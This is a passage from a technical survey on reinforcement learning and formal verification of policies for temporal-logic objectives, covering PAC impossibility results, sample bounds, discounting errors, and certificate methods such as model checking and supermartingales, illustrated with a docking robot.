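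With p = 10⁻⁶, 10,000 samples include an opening with a probability of only about 1%, so the learner fails with a probability of at least 0.495 in one of the worlds. Reducing the failure probability to 0.1 takes at least 1.6 million samples. Two million samples meets this lower bound at p = 10⁻⁶, but at p = 10⁻⁷ the bound rises to 16 million. Any number of samples fixed in advance is too small for some p, even though the environment never has more than three states and two actions.

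Yang and colleagues' lower bound holds even in an easier setting than usual, where the learner may sample any action in any state without having to get there first and may return a policy with unlimited memory.

### Which formulas escape

A formula is finitary if there is a number H such that the first H steps of a run always determine whether the run satisfies it. "The robot docks within ten steps" is finitary, but F dock, G dock, GF dock and FG dock are not.

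The two worlds can be adapted to GF dock by changing the labels so that the place with the buttons counts as a dock and the trapdoor leads to a place without one. A run then satisfies GF dock exactly if the robot leaves by the good exit. This works because a robot that stays docked forever satisfies GF dock, while one that leaves the dock permanently violates it, however long it stayed first. Yang and colleagues call such a sequence uncommittable.

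They show that every LTL formula that is not finitary has an uncommittable sequence. After any number of repetitions, either a satisfying sequence can still be continued into a violating one, or a violating sequence into a satisfying one. The proof uses a deterministic Rabin automaton for the formula, which must contain a reachable accepting cycle with a path to a rejecting cycle, or the reverse. Labelling the two worlds along these cycles can make the formula equivalent to "leave by the good exit", so the same lower bound applies.

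For finitary formulas, the learner combines the environment with an automaton that reaches a verdict within H steps, and receives a reward of 1 if the verdict is positive. This is an ordinary learning problem with a fixed horizon. A known algorithm solves it with roughly

|S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε

samples, up to logarithmic factors, where |S| counts the states of the product and |A| the actions. The automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but its size doesn't depend on any transition probability.

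An engineer could therefore replace GF dock with "dock within 1,000 steps" and get a guarantee. But if slow works only once in a million attempts, the best achievable probability of meeting this deadline is about 0.9. A learner that returns the fast policy then satisfies the guarantee, even though a robot that always goes slow would eventually dock with probability 1.

### Safety and average reward

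Alur and colleagues proved a similar result for safety at about the same time. They require a PAC learner to bound in advance how many of its successive policies are more than ε from optimal.

Suppose a robot must never fall, and it can either stay on one ledge or move permanently to a second. In world 1, the first ledge is sound and the second gives way with probability η at each step, where η is five in a million. In world 2, the second ledge is sound and the first gives way with probability η at each step. Suppose also that a learner comes with a guarantee that, with probability at least 0.9, at most 10,000 of its policies will be bad.

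1. In either world, no ledge gives way during the first 20,001 samples with a probability of at least 0.9.
2. With a probability of at least 0.8, the learner therefore sees no fall and most of its first 20,001 policies are good for the world it is in.
3. As long as nothing gives way, both worlds look like a third one in which both ledges are sound. In this third world, most of the policies must be good for world 1 with a probability of at least 0.8, and most must be good for world 2 with a probability of at least 0.8.
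4. For ε below 1/2, no policy is good for both worlds, so these two events cannot happen in the same training run. Their probabilities add up to at most 1, which contradicts step 3.

Alur and colleagues note that the proof can be adapted to reachability. The proof also rules out a PAC guarantee for long-run average reward, because an average can express safety exactly. Replacing the discounted sum with an average therefore removes the threshold for γ, but the number of samples needed still can't be bounded in advance.

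Yang and colleagues point out that their theorem determines for each formula whether a PAC learner exists, while Alur and colleagues show that at least one safety property has none.

### Fifteen learners, two environments

Yang and colleagues also tested whether existing learners slow down as the theorem predicts. They combined each of five reward schemes with each of three learning algorithms. The reward schemes were the plain reward for each accepting transition, the state-dependent discount of Bozkurt and colleagues, and the three schemes of Hahn and colleagues. The algorithms were Q-learning, double Q-learning (which keeps two tables of estimates to reduce overestimation) and SARSA (which updates towards the value of the action it takes next).

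One environment was the world with the two buttons. The probability p took five values from 0.1 to 0.001, and training used between 10 and 100,000 samples. Yang and colleagues repeated each setting until their estimate of how often the learner found a policy within 0.1 of optimal had a standard deviation of at most 0.01. For Q-learning with the state-dependent discount, this frequency rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples grew, for every p. Smaller values of p required more samples to reach 0.9. They report similar results for the other combinations.

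They describe this growth as exponential, but their lower bound grows only in proportion to 1/p. For δ = 0.1, the bound is 16 samples at p = 0.1 and about 1,600 at p = 0.001. They may mean that the number of samples grows by a constant factor from one setting to the next. Growth in proportion to 1/p also does this here, because each value of p is about a third of the one before.

The other environment was a grid with a goal and some traps, where each move fails with probability p and leaves the robot in place. This is weaker evidence because p ranged only from 0.9 to 0.6, so the chance of a successful move changed by at most a factor of four. As the grid is described, a smaller p also makes moves succeed more often, which should make learning easier rather than harder.

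Yang and colleagues conjecture that each reward scheme is PAC-learnable once its parameters are fixed. Such a guarantee would cover only the discounted value, and the right parameters would still depend on the transition probabilities.

### What extra information buys

The theorem assumes a learner that knows nothing about the transition probabilities. Several algorithms recover a guarantee by asking for one more number.

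The most common choice is p_min. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger used it in 2019 for an algorithm that can stop at any time and return a policy with a bound on its error. Yang and colleagues warn that this bound can be 1 when time runs out, in which case it gives no information about the policy.

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, use the ε-recurrence time T instead. For a Markov chain, T is the smallest number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the run has visited every state of some bottom component twice. By then, an observer can tell how the run will behave forever. For an MDP, T is the largest such time over all deterministic memoryless policies. For the docking robot, the slow policy determines T. With ε = 0.05, it needs 59 steps to dock with probability at least 0.95 and one more to visit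 the dock a second time, so T is 60. If slow works once in a million attempts, T is about 3 million.

The ω-PAC learner treats a state-action pair as known once it has tried the pair k times. It builds a model in which known pairs follow the observed frequencies and every unknown pair leads straight to acceptance. The best policy for this model therefore tries unknown pairs unless something equally good is available. The learner follows that policy for T steps, updates the model and repeats until the policy can no longer reach an unknown pair within T steps.

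The number k must be large enough to estimate each transition probability to within ε/(|S|T). For the docking robot, this tolerance is about 0.0003, and reaching it takes on the order of ten million tries per action. With high probability, the returned policy is then within 6ε of optimal.

Perez and colleagues also show how to bound T from p_min:

T ≤ 2|S| log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|).

For the docking robot, the bound is about 177,000, while the true value is 60. The bound is this high because it allows for a run that has to pass through all the states in a row by the least likely transitions.

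Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024), in *Reinforcement learning from reachability specifications*, give the learner the expected conditional distance, which measures how long it takes to reach the target. The name suggests that it counts only runs that get there. It is 20 steps for the slow policy and one for the fast one. They claim to be the first to learn policies for reachability without any assumption on the environment. This is fair in that they exclude no environment, but the distance is still information about the environment, and the impossibility theorem shows that some such information is necessary.

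Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis (2026) extend this distance to two-player games in *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives*. Their bound is polynomial in the distance, the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε and 1/δ.

### The price of "infinitely often"

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) gives the sharpest bounds. The agent should maximize the probability of visiting one set of states infinitely often, while visiting another set infinitely often with at least a given probability. For example, a robot might have to maximize the probability that it keeps serving several places, while ensuring that it keeps returning to its charger with a probability of at least 0.9.

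The constraint changes which policies are optimal. In one example from Wagner and colleagues, the agent can stay where it is, or leave and end up in the target or in a forbidden state with equal probability. It must avoid the forbidden state with a probability of at least 0.9, so the best it can do is leave with probability 0.2. No memoryless policy does this, because an agent that has the same positive probability of leaving at every step will certainly leave eventually. The agent has to decide at random once, at the start, whether to leave. Wagner and colleagues prove that choosing at random between two deterministic policies, each with one additional bit of memory, is always enough.

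Their learner identifies the end components, merges each into a single state, and solves a constrained average-reward problem on the reduced model. As in the work of Yang and colleagues, it can sample any action in any state. It needs about 1/p + B/ε² samples per state-action pair, where p is a lower bound on certain nonzero transition probabilities. The transient time B is the longest expected time, over all starting states and deterministic memoryless policies, before a run enters the states it will keep revisiting. A nearly matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better in general.

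The next table gives the values of these bounds for the docking robot with ε = 0.05, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Wagner and colleagues report the first two bounds, the second of which is due to Voloshin and colleagues (2022).

| Learner | Quantities in the bound | Bound | Docking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | T = 60 | \|S\|³\|A\|T³/ε⁴ steps in total | 2 × 10¹² |
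| Voloshin and colleagues | p_min = 0.05, B = 20 | 1/p_min + \|S\|²B/ε⁴ per state-action pair | 3 × 10⁷ |
| Wagner and colleagues | p = 0.05, B = 20 | 1/p + B/ε² per state-action pair | 8,000 |

The comparison is not quite fair to Perez and colleagues, because their learner has to reach a state before it can sample there. All three numbers are worst-case bounds, so a learner may need far fewer samples.

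Wagner and colleagues also compare objectives by the number of samples per state-action pair that is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. These numbers again omit logarithmic factors, and the discounted values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

| Objective | Samples per state-action pair |
|---|---|
| Discounted reward | 1/((1 − γ)ε²) |
| Long-run average reward | (B + H)/ε² |
| Reachability | B/ε² |
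| Visiting a set infinitely often | 1/p + B/ε² |

H measures how much the reward collected before the average settles down varies with the starting state.

In the discounted bound, 1/(1 − γ) replaces B. The user chooses γ, but B depends on the environment, so only the discounted learner's number of samples can be stated in advance. Under the first position on discounting, this advantage disappears because the required γ depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

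The extra 1/p for "infinitely often" comes from cases like the earlier waiting area, where at each step, with probability q, a signal sends the robot to a dock and back. The robot reaches this area in one step, so B is small whatever q is. But a learner needs about 1/q samples to see one signal and learn that waiting there satisfies GF dock. For F dock on the original docking robot, a tiny success probability makes B large, so B already reflects it.

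### Who could know these numbers?

An engineer who wrote the training simulator can often get a lower bound on p_min from the code. For example, if the simulator stores every probability as a multiple of 0.001, p_min is at least 0.001. But the guarantee then covers only the simulator, and the real robot may have a fault that the simulator lacks.

Outside a simulator, data cannot establish p_min, because an event that has not occurred in any of the trials, however many there are, could be either impossible or very rare. The value has to come from knowledge of the system's design, such as a component's specified failure rate.

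A wrong value of p_min can lead a learner to return the wrong policy without any warning. The staged learner keeps lowering its estimate of p_min, but a learner given p_min = 0.001 keeps that value. If *slow* actually works once in a million attempts, the second learner, set to 99% confidence, will most likely reject *slow* after about 4,600 failures and return the fast policy.

T and B are hard to know for a different reason. Engineers may have a good idea of how long a sensible policy takes to settle down, but both quantities are maxima over all deterministic memoryless policies, including absurd ones nobody has run. Overestimating T is safe, but doubling T multiplies the bound of Perez and colleagues by eight.

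The expected conditional distance is probably the easiest to estimate, because people know roughly how far away the dock is and how fast the robot drives. But this estimate fails in the same cases as the others. If slow works once in a million attempts, the distance is a million steps, and someone thinking of a two-minute drive would guess far too low.

### A bound on total failure instead

Majumdar and colleagues (2025) give a different kind of guarantee for LTL, based on regret. A learner's regret is the total shortfall of the policies it has used so far, compared with always using the best one. A learner is regret-free if its average shortfall tends to 0.

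Palasamudram and colleagues, who propose a rival method, object that a regret-free learner may return bad policies infinitely often, even if its failure probability is zero. Suppose a learner uses the fast policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the slow policy in all the others. Over 10,000 episodes it uses the fast policy 100 times, for a total shortfall of 10 and an average of 0.001 per episode. The average shortfall tends to 0, but the success probability does not converge, because it drops to 0.9 every time the learner uses the fast policy.

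This matters if someone stops training and deploys the latest policy, which may be one of the bad ones. Picking one of the past policies at random avoids the problem on average. Regret is arguably the better measure for a robot that learns while it works and whose failures are all about equally bad, because a learner that converges may still fail for a billion episodes first.

The impossibility theorem also limits regret bounds. If a learner's average regret were guaranteed to approach zero at the same known rate in every environment, then picking one of its first n policies at random would give a PAC guarantee for a large enough n. The theorem rules this out, so any explicit bound on regret must also depend on something about the environment.

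### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is a worst-case result. For every number of samples, there is some environment in which the learner fails, but that environment need not resemble any that engineers care about. Alur and colleagues observe that existing algorithms often work well in practice, and suggest that realistic environments may have structure that makes learning possible. The theorem also does not rule out convergence in the limit, which the staged learner achieves.

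It also concerns finding a nearly optimal policy rather than checking a given one. Checking a finite-memory policy in a known model takes no samples.

Checking by simulation also needs extra information if the model is unknown. For a fixed policy with a known recurrence time T, Perez and colleagues describe a simple method that simulates runs of length T, looks at the states in which each run has settled, and counts the runs that settled in an accepting component. With ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs, the estimate is within 2ε of the true probability with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.05, this requires 738 runs, or about 44,000 steps for the slow policy. Without a bound on T, a checker that sees a hundred steps end outside the dock cannot tell whether the robot would have docked later.

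## What a verifier can certify about a trained policy

After training, the policy is fixed, and the verifier has to determine what a computed value proves about it. If the value comes from a discounted calculation, what it proves depends on the property, because discounting makes the value too low for some properties and too high for others.

### Which way the discount errs

The table compares four true satisfaction probabilities with the results of discounted calculations. In the last row, accepting steps have the discount factor γ_B and all other steps have γ.

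| Property and behaviour | True probability | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| F dock; the robot always goes slow | 1 | discounted reachability, γ = 0.99 | 0.83 |
| G ¬failure; the robot fails with probability 10⁻⁵ at each step | 0 | discounted safety, γ = 0.99 | 0.999 |
| GF dock; the robot visits the dock 50 times and then never again | 0 | ζ-biased reward, ζ = 0.99 | 0.39 |
| GF dock; the robot docks every ten steps for ever | 1 | two discounts, γ = 0.999 and γ_B = 0.99 | 0.53 |

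Let τ be the step at which a run first reaches the dock, with γ^τ = 0 if it never does. Since γ^τ is at most 1 on runs that reach the dock, E[γ^τ] never exceeds the probability of reaching it. A verifier who computes E[γ^τ] = 0.83 can therefore certify that the robot docks with probability at least 0.83, without knowing whether γ is above any threshold. This bound is loose if the robot always docks, since the true probability is then 1.

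The same number also gives a guarantee for a deadline. Runs that dock after step H contribute at most γ^(H+1) each, so

P(τ ≤ H) ≥ (E[γ^τ] − γ^(H+1)) / (1 − γ^(H+1)).

For the slow policy and H = 100, this guarantees a probability of at least 0.74. The true figure is 0.994.

For bad events, a high discounted safety value does not certify that a policy is safe. If τ is the step of the first failure, E[γ^τ] is at most the probability of ever failing, so the discounted safety value 1 − E[γ^τ] is at least the true probability of staying safe. In the second row, the value is 0.999 for a robot that is certain to fail eventually.

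What the 0.999 does prove is that early failures are rare. A run that fails by step H has γ^τ ≥ γ^H, so

P(failure within H steps) ≤ E[γ^τ] / γ^H.

Here E[γ^τ] is about 0.00099, and the bound for 100 steps is 0.27%, compared with a true probability of 0.10%. For 689 steps or more, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. To cover a longer period, a verifier can recompute the value with a larger γ. If failures are rare and equally likely at every step, γ = 1 − 1/H is close to the best choice for a period of H steps. With γ = 0.9999, the bound for 10,000 steps is 25%, and the true probability is 9.5%.

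The ζ-biased reward also overestimates the satisfaction probability, because a run that accepts n times and then never again gets 1 − ζⁿ instead of 0. The expected value is therefore an upper bound on that probability, which does not help show that a policy is good.

The verifier can get a lower bound on the probability of GF dock by applying the reward to its negation, FG ¬dock. The automaton for FG ¬dock collects the most reward by committing at the start to the robot never docking. If the robot then docks at step τ, the run has accepted τ times and its value is 1 − ζ^τ. Subtracting the expected value from 1 gives the lower bound, E[ζ^τ]. For the slow policy with ζ = 0.99, the bound is 0.83, the same as the discounted reachability value.

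With two discounts, the expected return can be too low or too high. It is too low in the last row of the table, but with the same settings, a robot that spends 50 steps at the dock and then leaves for ever gets about 0.39 instead of 0. For fixed discounts, the expected return alone is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value.

### With an exact model

A verifier who has an exact finite model does not need to discount, because the satisfaction probability solves a system of linear equations.

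Numerical error can still make the computed probability wrong. Suppose the action *slow* works once in a million attempts. Value iteration starting from 0 then changes the value by at most one millionth per sweep, so a program that stops when the changes fall below 10⁻⁵ will report a probability of about 0, although the true value is 1.

Two inequalities rule out such mistakes. Let f be the right-hand side of the equations. If nonnegative numbers u satisfy f(u) ≤ u in every state, they are upper bounds on the true probabilities, because iterating f from 0 never rises above them. If numbers l satisfy f(l) ≥ l in every state and are 0 wherever the robot cannot reach the target, they are lower bounds.

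For the robot that chooses by tossing a coin, f(x) = 0.475 + 0.475x. Since f(0.91) is about 0.907, which is below 0.91, and f(0.90) is about 0.903, which is above 0.90, the probability lies between 0.90 and 0.91. Anyone can check this in one sweep without trusting the program that found the bounds. Requiring l to be 0 in hopeless states rules out the spurious solutions that arise when, for example, slow never works.

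Applying this to a neural policy first requires a list of the states that the policy can reach. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that builds this list. The tool starts in the initial state, runs the network to get an action, adds every state the action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. The result is a Markov chain that the model checker Storm can analyse.

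The tool queries the unmodified network once for each reachable state, so a larger network only makes each query slower. By contrast, exact step-wise verifiers can need time exponential in the size of the network, as Marzari and colleagues explain.

The next table gives results from Gross and colleagues, who used a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

| Environment | States in the MDP | States in the chain | Transitions in the chain | Time to build (s) | Time to check (s) |
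|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 507 | 5 | 0 |
| Crazy Climber (Atari) | 57,344 | 8,193 | 32,772 | 175 | 0 |
| James Bond (Atari) | 172,032 | 159,744 | 1,105,920 | 1,997 | 0.28 |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 29,256,683 | 3,106 | 226 |
| Collision avoidance, 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 52,433,826 | 3,909 | 314 |
| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 89,198,366 | 6,619 | failed |

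The full MDP for the 10 × 10 grid has about 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on it. Fixing the policy removes three quarters of the transitions, though nearly all the states remain. The largest chain the tool could check has about 1.8 million states and took a little over 70 minutes in total. A machine with more memory would presumably handle larger chains, but each additional cell along the side of the grid increases the number of states by about two thirds.

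On the 11 × 11 grid, the expected time to collision is about 546 steps. Because this time is finite, a collision is certain to happen eventually, so this policy satisfies "never collide" with probability 0. The expected time is much more informative here than the satisfaction probability.

Some policies visit only a small part of the model. *COOL-MC* (2026), a case study with the same tool, checks a neural network that orders blood platelets for a regional blood bank. The full MDP has 1,684,220 states, but the policy can reach only 5,209 of those relevant to running out of stock. The probability of an empty stock within 200 steps (100 days, at two steps per day) is 2.9%. It rises steadily with the horizon up to 400 steps, the longest tested. The 2.9% is meaningful only with its horizon, because if an empty stock remains possible from every reachable state, it will eventually happen with probability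 1.

The tool can also handle a policy whose sensors are too coarse. If a taxi's fuel gauge cannot distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10, the tool allows, at each of these levels, every action the network would choose at any of them. The result is an MDP instead of a Markov chain because some choices remain open. The lowest and highest probabilities of satisfying the property in this MDP bound the probability that the taxi satisfies it.

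Policies with a recurrent neural network are harder to verify because their memory is a vector of real numbers, and the verifier must determine which vectors can occur. Marzari and colleagues note that the usual approximations include vectors that no history produces, which leads to false alarms or overly cautious results.

### With a learned or abstracted model

The verifier often estimates the transition probabilities from data, so each estimate comes with an interval. This gives a robust MDP in which the policy is fixed and only the transition probabilities can vary within their intervals. The lowest satisfaction probability over these variations is a valid lower bound as long as all the intervals contain the true values.

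In the earlier example with 10,000 attempts at going slow, the guaranteed probability of GF dock was only 0.51, because a breakdown that never occurred in the data could still have a probability of up to 3.3%. The guaranteed discounted value for γ = 0.99 was 0.44.

If the engineers know from the design that slow cannot break the robot, the same data give much better guarantees. The success probability is at least 0.034, so the robot docks eventually with probability 1, and the discounted value is at least 0.77. Without this knowledge, even a million attempts guarantee only that GF dock holds with probability at least 0.94.

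A robot moves in a continuous space, so the verifier may first have to group its states into a finite number of classes. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange and colleagues (2021) learn such a grouping from runs of the trained policy. They train a neural network to compress each state into a discrete code, and they also learn a finite MDP on these codes and a simplified copy of the policy. A model checker can then analyse the copy in the finite MDP. The samples give a statistical bound on the mismatch between this MDP and the real environment.

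Discounting limits the effect of the mismatch. If the model misplaces at most 0.0001 of the probability at each step, the robustness bound implies that the discounted value for γ = 0.99 is off by at most 0.0099. But sampled runs give little evidence about the mismatch in states that the policy rarely visits, so the guarantee may not hold for a robot that starts somewhere unusual.

*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) criticises the earlier method for needing many training steps and careful tuning. Its own method uses a different measure of distance between distributions and distils policies up to ten times faster. The distilled policies perform as well as the originals and sometimes better, which the paper attributes to distillation removing some of the originals' fragile behaviour.

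The certificate covers only the simplified copy, so an engineer who verifies the copy and then deploys the original network has no guarantee from the model checker, even if the two seem to behave alike.

### With samples only

Without a model, the verifier can still run the policy many times and count the runs that satisfy the property. *Statistical Model Checking* (2010), an overview of this method, notes that it works for any stochastic system in which the property has a well-defined probability. The size of the neural network and the number of states don't matter. But the system must have no unresolved choices, because simulation cannot cover everything an opponent might do.

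The basic method needs properties that a finite run can decide, and a discounted value comes close to being one. For γ = 0.99, 459 steps are enough to determine a run's discounted reachability value to within 0.01. The number of runs follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its expectation. For a sampling error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, the verifier needs

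n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,444.4,

or 18,445 runs. The total error is then at most 0.02, and the total cost is about 8.5 million steps.

The verifier can use less computation by treating discounting as a chance of stopping. It ends each run with probability 0.01 at every step and counts the runs that reach the target first. The expected fraction of these runs is exactly E[γ^τ], so stopping early adds no error. Each run lasts at most 100 steps on average, so 18,445 runs take at most about 1.8 million steps on average.

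The undiscounted probability of F dock cannot be estimated reliably from runs cut short in this way. Suppose the 18,445 runs of 459 steps come from a robot whose slow action works once in a million attempts. About eight of the runs will reach the dock, which suggests a probability of 0.0005, although the true probability is 1. If slow never works, the true probability is 0, and the data look almost the same. As with learning, no run length fixed in advance avoids this problem. The discounted values of the two robots are about 0.0001 and 0, so confusing them causes hardly any error.

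Additional knowledge about the model can justify stopping runs early. *The Bouquet Algorithm for Model Checking Unbounded Until* (2019) describes methods that use the size of the model, the smallest transition probability or the subdominant eigenvalue of the transition matrix. That eigenvalue is the largest in absolute value after 1, and it measures how quickly a chain approaches its long-run behavior. For the slow policy it is 0.95, and the robot is still out after t steps with probability 0.95ᵗ, so runs of 90 steps keep the error from stopping early below 0.01. If slow works once in a million attempts, the eigenvalue is 0.999999 and the runs must last about 4.6 million steps for the same error bound.

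The verifier can use p_min, which *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015) defines for Markov chains, to decide separately for each run when to stop. It tracks which states keep recurring and stops once each has come up so often that the run would very probably have left these states if an exit existed. For p_min = 0.05, 90 visits to each state are again enough for 99% confidence. The method doesn't work in a continuous state space, because the verifier has to recognise recurring states and the robot practically never returns to exactly the same one.

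Rare failures need a different calculation. For the robot that fails with probability 10⁻⁵ per step, the 18,445 runs would give a discounted failure value of about 0.001, with a possible error of up to 0.02. Dividing by 0.99¹⁰⁰ to bound the probability of failure within 100 steps also magnifies the error, giving a bound of almost 6%. Counting the failures in the first 100 steps of the same runs is far more precise, since about 18 of the runs would fail by then. The verifier should use the discounted bound only if the runs are no longer available.

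If n runs of H steps contain no failure, then with 95% confidence the probability of failure within H steps is at most about 3/n. Showing that this probability is below one in a million therefore takes about three million runs without a failure.

### Neural policies and continuous states

When states are continuous and the dynamics are known, some tools compute a region that contains every state the robot could be in after one step, two steps, and so on. Each region is a little too large, and the excess accumulates. According to Marzari and colleagues, this makes the results more conservative as the horizon grows, so the method is unsuitable for behaviour that never ends.

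Step-wise verifiers avoid this problem by ignoring the dynamics. Some map the inputs for which the network chooses an unsafe action. In a comparison by Marzari and colleagues on an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method needed 6,352 seconds, while a probabilistic one found 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. Neither result measures how often the aircraft will enter the region. But if a verifier shows that the probability of failure is at most p per step in every state, the probability of failure within H steps is at most Hp. This holds in any environment where the per-step bound is correct.

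Another approach extends the inequality f(u) ≤ u from finite lists of numbers to functions on infinite state spaces. A function that satisfies the inequality is a supermartingale, meaning its expected next value is never higher than its current value.

Suppose a robot moves one metre towards its dock with probability 0.6 and one metre away with probability 0.4 at each step. It can drift arbitrarily far away, so the model has infinitely many states. Its distance from the dock falls by 0.2 metres per step on average. The distance cannot become negative, so it cannot keep falling at this rate for ever, and the robot therefore reaches the dock with probability 1. From 10 metres away, it takes 50 steps on average.

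To verify GF dock, suppose the robot must start again 10 metres away after each visit to the dock. The distance now rises by 10 metres at the dock and still falls by 0.2 metres on average everywhere else. If the robot visited the dock only finitely often, the distance would keep falling on average forever after the last visit, which is impossible because a distance cannot be negative. GF dock therefore holds with probability 1.

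*Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) generalises this argument to all omega-regular properties. Its certificates use a Streett condition, which is a set of pairs of state sets A and B. For each pair, a run that visits A infinitely often must also visit B infinitely often. Each pair needs a nonnegative function that falls by a fixed amount on average in A, may rise by a bounded amount in B, and does not rise on average elsewhere. In the example, A contains every state and B contains only the dock.

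These certificates prove satisfaction with probability 1. A supermartingale can also certify a lower probability. Suppose the docking robot stays at the dock once it arrives, and there is a pit 20 metres from the dock. If x is the robot's distance from the dock in metres, the function 1.5^(x−20) equals 1 at the pit, and its average value stays the same from step to step, so it is a nonnegative supermartingale. A nonnegative supermartingale that starts at v reaches 1 with probability at most v, so a robot that starts 10 metres from the dock falls into the pit with probability at most 1.5⁻¹⁰, or about 1.7%.

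Such bounds were already known for safety and reachability. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) gives the first such bounds for all omega-regular properties, using the product of the system with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton.

These methods look for a suitable function by fixing a template, such as a polynomial with unknown coefficients, and searching for coefficients that satisfy the inequalities. If the search succeeds, the property holds without discounting and for infinitely many states. A failed search is inconclusive because a different template might have worked, so the failure rate matters a great deal in practice. *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (2026) relaxes the requirement that the function be nonnegative and reports a substantially higher success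 rate.

The algorithms of Abate and colleagues and of Henzinger and colleagues require dynamics and policies that polynomials can describe, which excludes most neural networks. One can train a second neural network as the certificate, but that network also needs to be verified. Marzari and colleagues conclude that such certificates move the work of verification elsewhere without eliminating it.

Discounting reappears in a method for deterministic continuous systems. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, describe the target by a function g that is negative inside it and nonnegative outside. The value of a state x is the lowest number

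e^(−λr) g(state after r seconds)

that the robot can achieve at any time r ≥ 0, where λ is the discount rate. Multiplying by a positive number does not change a sign, so the value is negative exactly if the robot can reach the target. At the same time, discounting turns the equation for the value into a contraction with a single solution. To check a fixed policy, one uses the policy's own path instead of the best one.

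The yes-or-no answer is therefore exact for every λ > 0, but the method must distinguish small values from 0. Over an infinite horizon, e^(−λr) g tends to 0 on a path that never reaches the target, so states that cannot reach the target have the value 0. Suppose g falls to −0.5 in the target and λ is 1 per second, the rate that El-Hajj and colleagues use. A state from which the robot needs 10 seconds to reach the target then has a value of about −0.00002. A learned value function with an error of 0.01 cannot be used to reliably tell whether the robot can reach a target more than about 4 seconds away.

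El-Hajj and colleagues test the method on systems with two and three state variables. The learned values closely match those of a conventional solver, but there is no proof that learning with a neural network converges to them. El-Hajj and colleagues leave random dynamics to future work. With random dynamics, the sign of a value would show only whether success is possible, not its probability.

### What no certificate covers

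Every result above assumes that the labels are correct. If the sensor reports "dock" when the robot is parked beside the charger, a proof of GF dock holds only for the sensor's reports, and the battery still runs flat. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) verifies a policy for maintaining three bridges and treats the inspectors' condition ratings as the true state, although inspectors can differ by several points on the ten-point scale. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) automatically assigns medical labels to numbered states using rules the user writes. This saves a lot of work, but a mistake in one rule affects every state the rule applies to.

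The model can be wrong as well. Gross finds that the bridge policy violates the safety requirement with probability 3.5% over 20 years, whereas the best possible policy has a probability of 0. Comparing the two helps show whether training went well. But we can learn little about real bridges from the 3.5%, as Gross acknowledges, because the transition probabilities are artificial. The platelet model caps daily demand at 20 units, which changes the distribution only slightly but removes the days of extreme demand, when the blood bank is most likely to run out.

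Even a correct model can become outdated. Manganaris and colleagues note that learned robot policies often generalise poorly to conditions outside their training. Verification can cover changes that someone has anticipated. Gross and colleagues, for example, recheck their taxi policies for cars with different fuel tanks, which is possible only because tank size is a parameter of the model. A new kind of obstacle, or a floor that gets more slippery every year, requires a new model and a new check.

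Finally, the property may not express what its author wanted. A robot that never moves satisfies "never collide" in a world where nothing else moves. GF dock requires the robot to visit its dock infinitely often but sets no limit on the time between visits, so a verifier can prove that the property holds with probability 1 for a robot that returns once a year, even if its battery lasts only eight hours.
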